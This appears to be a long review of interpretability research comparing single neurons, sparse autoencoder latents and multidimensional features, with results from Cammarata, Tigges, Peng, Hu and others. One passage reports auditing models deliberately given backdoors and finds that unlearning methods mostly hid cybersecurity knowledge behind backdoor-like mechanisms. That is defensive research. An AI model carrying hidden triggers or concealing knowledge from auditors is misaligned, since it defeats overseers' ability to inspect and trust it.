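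These results remove one of the main reasons for preferring latents, which was that they give smaller circuits. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error. But grammatical agreement is a narrow task, and the Llama comparison used only one published family of autoencoders; newer ones might do better. A small circuit also does not imply that each of its neurons has one meaning. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts could belong to one small circuit for cats and another for cars.

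In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons. Working by hand with the help of automatic descriptions, they selected 23 of these and sorted them into six categories: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier researchers had found the same six categories in a different model, using learned units similar to SAE latents.

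The researchers then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capitals of other states. Rescaling any group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes matched the group's supposed role. Rescaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") in most of the 50 questions.

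The groups are easier to name than the neurons in them. The Dallas group consists of one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas, so "Dallas" describes what the two contribute together on this question. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and the circuit has more than 200 others. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

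### Cammarata's hypothesis

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have such clear roles. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made polysemantic neurons well known, and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. The essay presents a working hypothesis that networks are legible as they are, and that researchers, Cammarata among them, misread the best-known evidence of superposition, including a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons.

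The disagreement is partly about what happens when a network runs short of neurons. On the superposition account, the network begins to assign unrelated features to the same neuron only because they don't interfere with each other. Many such arrangements would work almost equally well, so knowing which features share a neuron would reveal very little. Cammarata thinks the network instead keeps grouping related features and makes the groups coarser.

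To test this, Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size. They were broadly legible at every size. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is evidence against the superposition account for these networks, since the smallest ones should have contained the most arbitrary mixtures. It is also a problem for the definition that Elhage and colleagues preferred, on which a feature is a property that reliably has its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. If "car" has its own neuron in a small network and only particular kinds of car have theirs in a large one, the list of features depends on how large a network researchers examine.

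Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the neurons look even less coherent. Network designers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such improvements and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. The size of the model and the training data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't have made the original hard to interpret.

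That inference goes beyond what the percentage shows. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement, and a short label can seem to fit a set of pictures without predicting when the neuron will fire. An image classifier also performs a much narrower task than a language model, which must process grammar, facts and code.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The estimates are for neuron poles:

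| Share of poles | Description |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

These are shares of poles, and each neuron has two. If the two poles of each neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could still differ. Cammarata found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. By contrast, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

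Some of that increase may come from what researchers count as a single topic. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Raters could disagree about whether each neuron responds to one topic or several, depending on how strict they are.

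The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Cammarata found that in its supposedly unrelated functions, the Titanic neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text. Cammarata puts little weight on the exact score and included one partly because early readers wanted a rough number. About 97% of neurons in the sets examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but the samples were small.

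### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined a spelling pattern and an unrelated phrase, although "diy" connects the two.

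*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes a similar chain in an image network. A neuron might start by responding to yellow rapeseed flowers, and its responses might then spread to other yellow things and to round ones. They might also spread from the flowers to dogs standing in flower fields, and the neuron might end up responding to broccoli. Looking at both poles of a neuron can also reveal a pattern. According to 高, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 detects V-shaped outlines, such as a fox's pointed face, at its positive pole and round shapes at its negative pole.

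A long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything, especially when researchers look for the connection afterwards. Watching neurons during training helps with this problem because it shows the order in which the responses appeared. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still gives messy deep layers, and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret. Their responses were spreading to reasonably related things, but too far. Predicting what a neuron will start responding to next would be a harder test.

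Even when a neuron's history is orderly, if it adds the same vector to the residual stream for "iy" and for "do it yourself", later layers need other information to tell the two apart. Researchers therefore also have to look at how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

### What neurons do within circuits

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, took up that question in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. They considered three ways in which neurons might be the wrong units. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, so that only clusters or directions could be interpreted. A neuron might take extreme values on such varied inputs that no short description could cover them. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict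 when and how strongly a neuron fires.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes an experiment that began by testing which activations matter. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left unchanged a shared expert that processes every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The selection changes from token to token, and a neuron that the researchers switch off on one word may be essential on the next, so the result does not mean that most neurons are dispensable. It does suggest that a neuron matters mainly when it fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues place most of a neuron's influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd. If that is right, researchers describing a neuron can ignore many of the weak responses that made neurons look mixed.

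The 2.9% is an average over all tokens, so it could hide larger damage to a few difficult predictions. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons if the shared expert is included. It also found that larger models need more neurons per token to stay within the same loss.

The results also may not carry over to models without experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports significantly less polysemanticity among neurons in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, where every token passes through the whole MLP. This may be because the router sends each expert only a narrow range of related tokens. Cammarata, however, found dense and mixture-of-experts models roughly similar. *The Expert Strikes Back* also proposes treating a whole expert, a larger unit than the neuron, as an interpretable module.

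To work out a neuron's roles, Tigges and colleagues traced its connections when it fired. In each case, they identified which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. These connections form a subcircuit, a small part of the network around that neuron. The researchers then grouped similar subcircuits into what they call modes. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both, and a neuron that fires on two passages for different reasons has two modes. This method avoids having to decide in advance whether the passages are about one concept, a decision that can by itself determine whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic.

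Most of the neurons had a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the rest. The others had only a few. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and claim only that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a separate study of what neurons add to the residual stream. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

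This claim is weaker than "one neuron, one feature". If "feature" means a property of the input, a neuron with three modes helps represent three features, even if it is a single unit of computation.

### Testing the descriptions

Labels for neurons are easy to write and hard to trust, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict anything. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language. The tests relied on these descriptions, without access to the neuron's own activations:

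- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and a passage, and decided whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
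- **Writing.** A model used the description to write new text for the neuron. Some of it produced higher activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the least demanding of these tests. Random passages seldom resemble the ones that activate a given neuron, so even the label "American states" might score well for a Colorado neuron. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would better test whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular.

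Simulation requires much more, because the prediction has to be about right on each token and also have the right effect on the model. The 73% is a share of the damage that the best available substitute could repair. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and that substitute could repair 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean that the description repaired 5.84. However, the test covers only strong activations, and the description leaves out some of a neuron's behaviour.

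The writing test is the counterpart of synthesising images for a vision neuron. If a passage written from the description excites the neuron more than any natural text does, the description must have captured something that drives it, though it could still have missed another cause.

In all three lines of work, Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. This is the best evidence so far that the short descriptions cover the part of a neuron's behaviour that matters. But it comes from one model, and the missing 27% in the simulation test may reflect structure that the descriptions don't capture.

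### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap asked whether neurons are also useful for safety work. Since a neuron's output vector is fixed, they think of the neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Researchers can add the same vector to the residual stream to change the model's behavior, or monitor the neuron's activation to detect a kind of text. Neither use requires training or labelled examples. To choose neurons, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, which drew on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, automatic descriptions, and a readout of what its output vector contributes.

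In open-weight models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods, which can use directions spread across many neurons. These results would be hard to explain if neurons were hopeless mixtures of concepts, but the steering result gives no reason to think that single neurons are the only workable units.

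Neurons have a clearer advantage for comparing two versions of a model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, changes the weights but normally keeps the same neurons, so researchers can compare each one before and after. Arora and colleagues point out that learned dictionaries are harder to follow through training because they require extra computation. Shone and Dunlap made this comparison in models deliberately given hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which a particular trigger sets off. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, and that the neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviours.

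They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms resembling backdoors. Changes in individual neurons helped to show how these mechanisms worked.

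## The view that sparse directions are the units

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script in a transformer that had no single neuron for it. If most features are like this one, researchers who look at neurons one at a time will miss them. On the strongest version of this view, a network has a definite set of features, each a fixed direction in activation space, and most of these directions involve many neurons.

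### From superposition to dictionary learning

A layer of a language model has a few thousand dimensions, far fewer than the number of people, places, topics and grammatical patterns that help to predict text. If the network represents each of these with its own direction, it has to use superposition, and most of them can't have their own neuron.

To separate such features, a method has to exploit the fact that they are rarely on together; choosing different axes would not be enough. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and each is on with probability p. A ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however rare the features are, because the other feature adds equal variance along the shared dimension. A linear probe could therefore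 score poorly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

Two older fields, sparse coding and compressed sensing, had already studied how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller number of measurements. Their methods include dictionary learning, which searches for a set of directions so that each activation can be described using only a few of them. Sparse autoencoders approximate this method.

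Three directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, illustrate why this can work. If only one feature is on at a time, the activations lie along three rays, and the directions are visible in a plot. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the main axes of a data set, would miss them because it returns directions at right angles, and a plane has room for only two. If the three features are equally common and equally strong, the data also vary equally in every direction, so no pair of axes fits them better than another.

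The weakest step in the argument is the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the network represents each property as a direction. Elhage and colleagues built their toy networks to satisfy this assumption, but it needs separate evidence for a trained network.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues take the hypothesis as a postulate and work out what would follow from it. In their terms, a dictionary is a set of directions of length 1 and a rule that gives each direction a strength of zero or more on every input. The dictionary size, M, is the total number of features, and the description length, K, is the largest number of features that any single input needs. The headline about Djokovic and Nadal, for example, needs only a few of the M features the network represents, and K must be at least that number.

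They also require different short descriptions to produce clearly different activations. Formally, there must be a fixed number γ > 0 such that

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The limit is 2K because subtracting one description of K features from another leaves at most 2K non-zero entries. The three directions in the plane meet this requirement for K = 1. They fail it for K = 2, because the three vectors add up to zero.

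The postulate is that some dictionary of size M and description length K gives the network's activation exactly on every input. Peng and colleagues call the dictionary's features atomic features, or atoms.

Their main theorem also needs a richness condition, which requires every set of K features to occur in sufficiently varied proportions. For example, with K = 2, if "Wimbledon" were always exactly half as strong as "tennis", a single direction could replace the pair. The condition rules this out by requiring that the pairs of strengths do not all fall on a finite number of lines through zero. Even unlikely combinations, such as algebraic geometry and mashed potato, must meet it. The condition is an idealisation that no finite collection of texts can strictly meet, since finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

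Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly. Suppose there are a million atoms and no input needs more than 50 of them.

| Features in the other dictionary | Most features used on one input | Can it be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 49 or fewer | No |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | Only if it is the same dictionary in another order |
| 999,999 or fewer | 50 to 99 | No |
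| 999,999 or fewer | 100 or more | The theorem does not rule it out |

Leaving out even one feature therefore means that some input needs at least twice as many directions as before. In the proof, richness implies that any K atoms can be rebuilt from one short list of the competitor's directions. If the competitor always uses fewer than 2K directions at once, each atom can then be matched with a different one of its directions, so it must have at least M directions. After the researchers proved narrower versions of the paper's theorems, AI proved the final versions, which the proof checker Lean verified.

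A related result is stronger for typical dictionaries. For almost every choice of atomic directions, an exact dictionary of size M′, if M′ exceeds the number of dimensions d, needs a description length of at least

1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

In a 4,096-dimensional space, a dictionary with 10% fewer features would have to use at least 411 of them on some input, no matter how small K is.

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with a game in which a player has to describe daily life with a limited vocabulary. If the player sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, they could invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves one word in the dictionary and one in each description. But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to add a word such as "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". The dictionary would then have two words, as many as if it contained "tree" and "sidewalk", and a lone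 tree would take two words to describe instead of one. The invented word saves words only as long as trees and sidewalks always appear together.

The theorem shows that if a network's activations are exact sums of this kind, and the combinations are rich enough, the network has only one efficient set of atoms. It doesn't show that any network meets these conditions. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count against the postulate, since autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents. Even if the atoms are unique, showing that the network uses them requires an intervention.

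### The recovery principle

Real autoencoders are much smaller than a complete dictionary would be, learn from a particular collection of text, and reconstruct imperfectly. If a small dictionary could consist entirely of convenient mixtures like "sidewalktree", knowing that atoms exist would be of little practical use.

What Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle is a theorem about this case. Suppose an autoencoder has m latents, fewer than the number of atoms, and uses at most K of them on each input. Suppose also that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It will then recover every atom i for which

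pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atom i is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant independent of m and M. As the autoencoder grows, T(m) shrinks, so the recovered atoms include progressively rarer ones as well as the most common. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

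The principle requires that, for any two atoms, a minimum share of the inputs that contain the first lack the second. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together, no method could separate them. The strengths of the active atoms must also vary widely, and the researcher has to choose the right K, which nobody knows for a real network.

The guarantee is also numerically weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as frequent as the first, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m. A dictionary 32 times as large would guarantee less than six times as many atoms. Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders did much better than this in simulations on data they had generated from known atoms.

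The theory predicts that many latents in a small autoencoder will reappear in every larger one, and that autoencoders trained on different text will share the features that are common in both. It also predicts that a large enough dictionary will contain broad features alongside the narrower ones that fall under them, a prediction Peng and colleagues tested separately. Many researchers instead expected larger dictionaries to replace broad latents with ever finer ones.

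### Persistence across dictionary sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so a search system can find related texts by comparing vectors. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts with each model and trained nine autoencoders on the resulting vectors, doubling the number of latents from 512 up to 131,072.

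To compare two autoencoders, they paired latents one to one, allowing a pair only if the cosine similarity between the two latents' directions was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. They called a direction persistent if it had a partner in every larger autoencoder.

| Latents in the smaller autoencoder | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
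|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

For the 4,096-latent autoencoders, about 70% of directions had a match at all five larger sizes. The share was lower at 32,768, but the number of persistent directions kept rising, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini. If larger dictionaries only split old features, far fewer directions should have persisted through a 32-fold increase in size.

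The exact shares depend on the setup. Peng and colleagues let larger autoencoders use more latents at once, from 32 per text at the smaller sizes to 128 at the two largest. When they retrained the 4,096-latent autoencoders with 128 per text, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. The threshold of 0.7 is also lenient. Two vectors that just meet it share only about half of their squared length, so a match could be two mixtures with the same main component. Directions might also match while their latents respond to different texts, so the researchers repeated the test on the latents' activations. With a required correlation of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted.

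In simulations with 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions and eight atoms active at a time, between 93.6% and 96.1% of latents persisted, by a stricter correlation threshold of 0.8. The share was much lower for the embeddings. The chosen sparsity may have been wrong for them, or the postulate may be only roughly true of them.

The theory also predicts that common latents should be the ones that persist. In autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest autoencoders. These results support the recovery principle, although a simpler explanation would predict much the same. An autoencoder is trained on more examples of common patterns, so it should learn them more reliably whether or not they are atoms.

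### Persistence across training data

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections of text: the full collection, the data sets built from Wikipedia, the remaining data sets, and the two parts of a random split of the same data sets. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in an autoencoder trained on another collection, again at a threshold of 0.7. For the directions that PCA found, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

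The comparison with PCA shows that the similarity of the texts can't be the whole explanation. Two collections of English text have a lot in common, so any method might find similar directions in both, but PCA mostly did not. PCA is a weak baseline, however, because its directions must all be at right angles, and when the data vary almost equally along several of them, a small change in the data can rotate those directions. The collections also overlapped, since only two of the ten possible pairings, the ones Peng and colleagues designed as opposites, had no data sets in common.

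Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models. Of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest autoencoders, about 11,000 had a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the number was about 27,000. The shared latents included mechanical bearings, comments in source code and trigonometric half-angle identities. They suggest that different models may represent atoms from one common set, each model using its own directions, and that larger models learn more of the set. But 11,000 is only about 8% of the latents, and both autoencoders were trained on the same texts.

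All of these results concern embeddings, which are a model's final output. No later layer uses them, so the tests can't show whether a network computes with the atoms. An embedding also summarises a whole text rather than a single token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream. They also rebuilt curved arrangements of dates and colours from small sets of latents, to argue that such shapes are compatible with atoms.

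### Fidelity and stability

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) begins with the same sparse sum, but uses two scores to measure how well a proposed set of units fits it. Fidelity is the share of the variation in a network's activations that the units can reconstruct. Stability measures how distinguishable the units remain when several are active together.

The stability score comes from a classical condition in compressed sensing,

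μ < 1/(2K − 1)

where μ, the coherence, is the largest overlap between any two directions, and K is the largest number active at once. If the condition holds, no activation has two different descriptions that each use K directions or fewer. With K = 2 the overlap has to be below 1/3, so the three directions in the plane, which overlap by ½, fail. With K = 50 it has to be below 1/99, or about 0.01.

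That limit is too strict for a large dictionary to meet in full. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap among d directions in m dimensions:

√((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

Hu and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 221,000 directions for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. At least one pair of directions must then overlap by about 0.021 or more, so the condition can hold for every pair only if K is 24 or less.

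Hu and colleagues relax the condition with a stability score. The score is the largest share q for which the condition holds when they keep only the share q of pairs of directions that overlap least and the share q of inputs with the fewest active units. A score of 99.8% can leave out 0.2% of the pairs, or nearly 50 million in a dictionary of this size. They also replace the ordinary dot product with an adjusted one, because stretching the activation space and changing the next layer to compensate would alter the angles between directions without altering what the network does.

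Like Peng and colleagues, Hu and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem, but theirs concerns the strengths and not the dictionary. In a given dictionary that meets the condition, each activation has only one short description. Many dictionaries can meet this condition. Any complete set of axes at right angles, however they are rotated, has a coherence of zero and reconstructs every activation perfectly. High scores on both measures therefore can't show that a dictionary contains the network's own units.

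The main text of the paper describes neurons as the coordinates of the representation, which are at right angles and would score 100% on both measures. The experiments instead use the hidden units of the MLP, which are neurons in the usual sense, and take each unit's output vector as its direction. These vectors overlap, which affects the comparison with neurons.

Hu and colleagues found that neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B had high fidelity and low stability. Their fidelity is high because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Their low stability depends partly on what counts as active. K counts every nonzero activation, and neurons in these models are rarely at exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues found that, in a different model, most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations. Counting only those would make K much smaller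 and could give neurons a better score.

### Autoencoders with thresholds

Hu and colleagues then looked for an autoencoder that scores well on both measures, and they argue that it needs a threshold. Suppose ten atoms are active with strengths between 0.5 and 1, and no two directions overlap by more than 0.01. An inactive atom then reads at most 0.1, and an active atom reads at least 0.41, so any threshold between those values separates active atoms from inactive ones. A plain ReLU removes only negative readings, so it would let some of the interference through.

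The argument shows that an autoencoder with the right directions and thresholds would pick out the right atoms, but not that training will find those directions. The strengths that pass the threshold still contain some interference.

Their version, BiJumpReLU, learns a positive and a negative threshold for each latent and keeps any reading above the positive one or below the negative one. A latent can therefore have a negative strength, which Peng and colleagues' theory does not allow. The results below are averages over six layers of Gemma 2 2B, using activations from Wikipedia text.

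| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, a published set (65,000 latents) | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| Top-k, with k = 50 | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU, with one learned threshold | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU also had the highest average scores in the other seven comparisons, which included three more language models and two image generators, Stable Diffusion and FLUX.2. Its stability was always above 98%, and its fidelity ranged from 85.5% for Stable Diffusion to the 97.3% in the table. Its strong results on both text and images are a point in favour of sparse directions as a general description.

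The stability scores are weaker evidence about the learned directions than they seem, however. In 2,304 dimensions, about 37% of randomly chosen pairs of directions overlap by less than 1/99. A dictionary of random directions with K = 50 would therefore score about 37%, and the trained top-k autoencoder scored 39%. When Hu and colleagues lowered k to 20, its stability rose to 85%, but random directions would score about 78%. The measure depends mostly on how many latents are active at once, and that number varies across the table.

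BiJumpReLU's combination of high stability and high fidelity is harder to get by chance, because it requires reconstructing activations well from few latents. But the autoencoders had unusually many latents for the amount of training data. Each learned about 221,000 latents from 300,000 activation vectors, or fewer than two vectors per latent, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion vectors for smaller dictionaries. When there are so few vectors per latent, an autoencoder can do well by reserving latents for particular inputs.

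Hu and colleagues also checked whether stable units are easier to interpret. They sampled ten latents from each autoencoder and up to ten inputs that activated each latent. Each latent's score was the largest share of its sampled inputs that fitted a single description. A language model scored the text latents, with manual checks, and people scored the image latents. Across 40 combinations of data, model and autoencoder, this score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with stability. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. Latents that fire on only a few similar inputs would do well on both measures, so sparsity could explain part of the relationship.

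### Atoms and human concepts

If networks and people both describe the world with a few concepts at a time, they might arrive at the same ones. Peng and colleagues suggest this is one reason people can interpret so many latents. They point out that nearly all human languages have words for certain concepts, such as "river", "red" and "to drink".

Hu and colleagues tested the match using HowNet, a database in which experts describe words with about 2,500 basic units of meaning, called sememes. They treated each sememe as the set of entries labeled with it, and each atom as the set of entries that activate it. For each sememe, they then searched all layers for the atom whose set was closest to the sememe's set.

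Only about 1% of sememes had a single atom that matched them almost completely. For Gemma 2 2B, on average, 69% of the entries in the best atom's set belonged to the sememe, but they made up only 23% of the sememe's entries. Hu and colleagues then added atoms one at a time, choosing whichever improved the match most. The resulting combinations covered 99% of a sememe's entries with no loss of precision. They contained an average of 62 atoms for Gemma 2 2B, 54 for Gemma 2 9B and 58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

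The number of atoms needed varied a lot. Two were enough to recover all eight entries for Malawi in Gemma 2 2B. They also picked out "Kwacha", Malawi's currency, which HowNet had not tagged. The sememe for districts, with 1,076 entries, took 49 atoms in the same model. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are usually finer than human concepts and combine to form them. If so, editing one direction to change a concept may change only part of it.

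The procedure favours that conclusion to some extent, because the search could add any atom, from any layer, that improved the score. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers did not score higher, but a comparison with random lists of words would be a stronger check. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were also large relative to their training data, with about 147,000 latents per layer and only about 123,000 HowNet entries. Hu and colleagues left out atoms that responded to just one entry, but training does little to push an autoencoder with more latents than inputs towards learning broad categories. The atoms may be narrower than sememes partly because of the autoencoder's training, and not only because of how the network represents words.

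## The view that some features have several dimensions

In the theory of atomic features, each feature has one fixed direction and only its strength varies. This description fits a property like Arabic script, which a text can contain more or less of. It fits the day of the week less well, because Tuesday isn't a larger amount of Monday, and seven unrelated directions wouldn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Some researchers therefore think the day of the week is a single feature shaped like a circle, and that a network represents each day as a point on it. They make similar claims about colours, temperatures and positions in a line of text. Such a curve or surface in activation space is called a manifold.

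### Curve detectors as a circle

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which together cover every orientation, are an early example from vision. To simplify, suppose there are eight detectors spaced 45 degrees apart, and each has activation ReLU(cos φ), where φ is the angle between the curve and the detector's preferred orientation. For any given curve, at most four detectors are active and the rest stay at zero.

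| Orientation of the curve | Detector at −45° | Detector at 0° | Detector at 45° | Detector at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the list of eight activations traces a closed loop. The orientation can be recovered by adding up eight arrows, one for each detector, that point in the detectors' preferred orientations and are as long as their activations. The sum points exactly along the curve's orientation, even at 22.5 degrees, which no detector prefers. If the curve is fainter and all the activations halve, the sum points the same way but is half as long. The eight neurons therefore encode two numbers, the curve's orientation and how strongly it is present.

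One could describe this as eight features, one per neuron, or as a single two-dimensional feature that the neurons sample at eight points. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so choosing between them requires a criterion.

### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed one. They define a feature of d dimensions as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to each input in some set, and they call the feature active on that set. Since anyone can bundle two unrelated features into a pair, they also need to exclude mere bundles. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its axes, its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

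- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- **Mixture:** the parts are never active together. The example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. The examples and real activations meet the conditions only approximately. Latitude and longitude, for instance, are not quite independent for places on land, because of the shapes of the continents. Engels and colleagues therefore turned the conditions into two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that the two parts share across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs for which a single coordinate is close to zero, across all rotations and shifts.

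Seven equally common days of the week, evenly spaced on a circle, score well on both measures. The two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits of information however the axes are rotated, whereas separable parts share none. No straight line passes close to more than two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own direction, any one breed's coordinate is zero on six out of seven inputs, so the mixture index is 86%.

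Engels and colleagues then restated the superposition hypothesis so that each feature has its own small subspace, nearly at right angles to the others, and can take any position within it. In their version, a network's activation is still a sum of a few features out of a very large number, and a feature that is a single direction is the one-dimensional case.

### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features in language models. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two latents, but both would usually be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They expected the autoencoder to learn many latents pointing to different parts of the circle instead, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. So they grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the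 resulting shapes.

In GPT-2, they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, they found them for days and months. The days cluster in GPT-2 also scored as less separable and less of a mixture than typical clusters.

A circle is a convenient shape for calendar arithmetic. Put Monday at (1, 0) and let each later day be a further turn of 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4. Moving forward by two days is then a rotation by φ = 102.9 degrees, which takes any point (x, y) to

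(x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Monday moves to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Saturday, at 257.1 degrees, moves to 360 degrees, which is Monday again. If the network numbered the days from 0 to 6 along a straight line, Saturday plus two would be 7, and it would need an extra step to get back to 0. With seven unrelated directions, it could still learn the right answers, but it would have to learn the result for each day separately, whereas the rotation is the same for every day.

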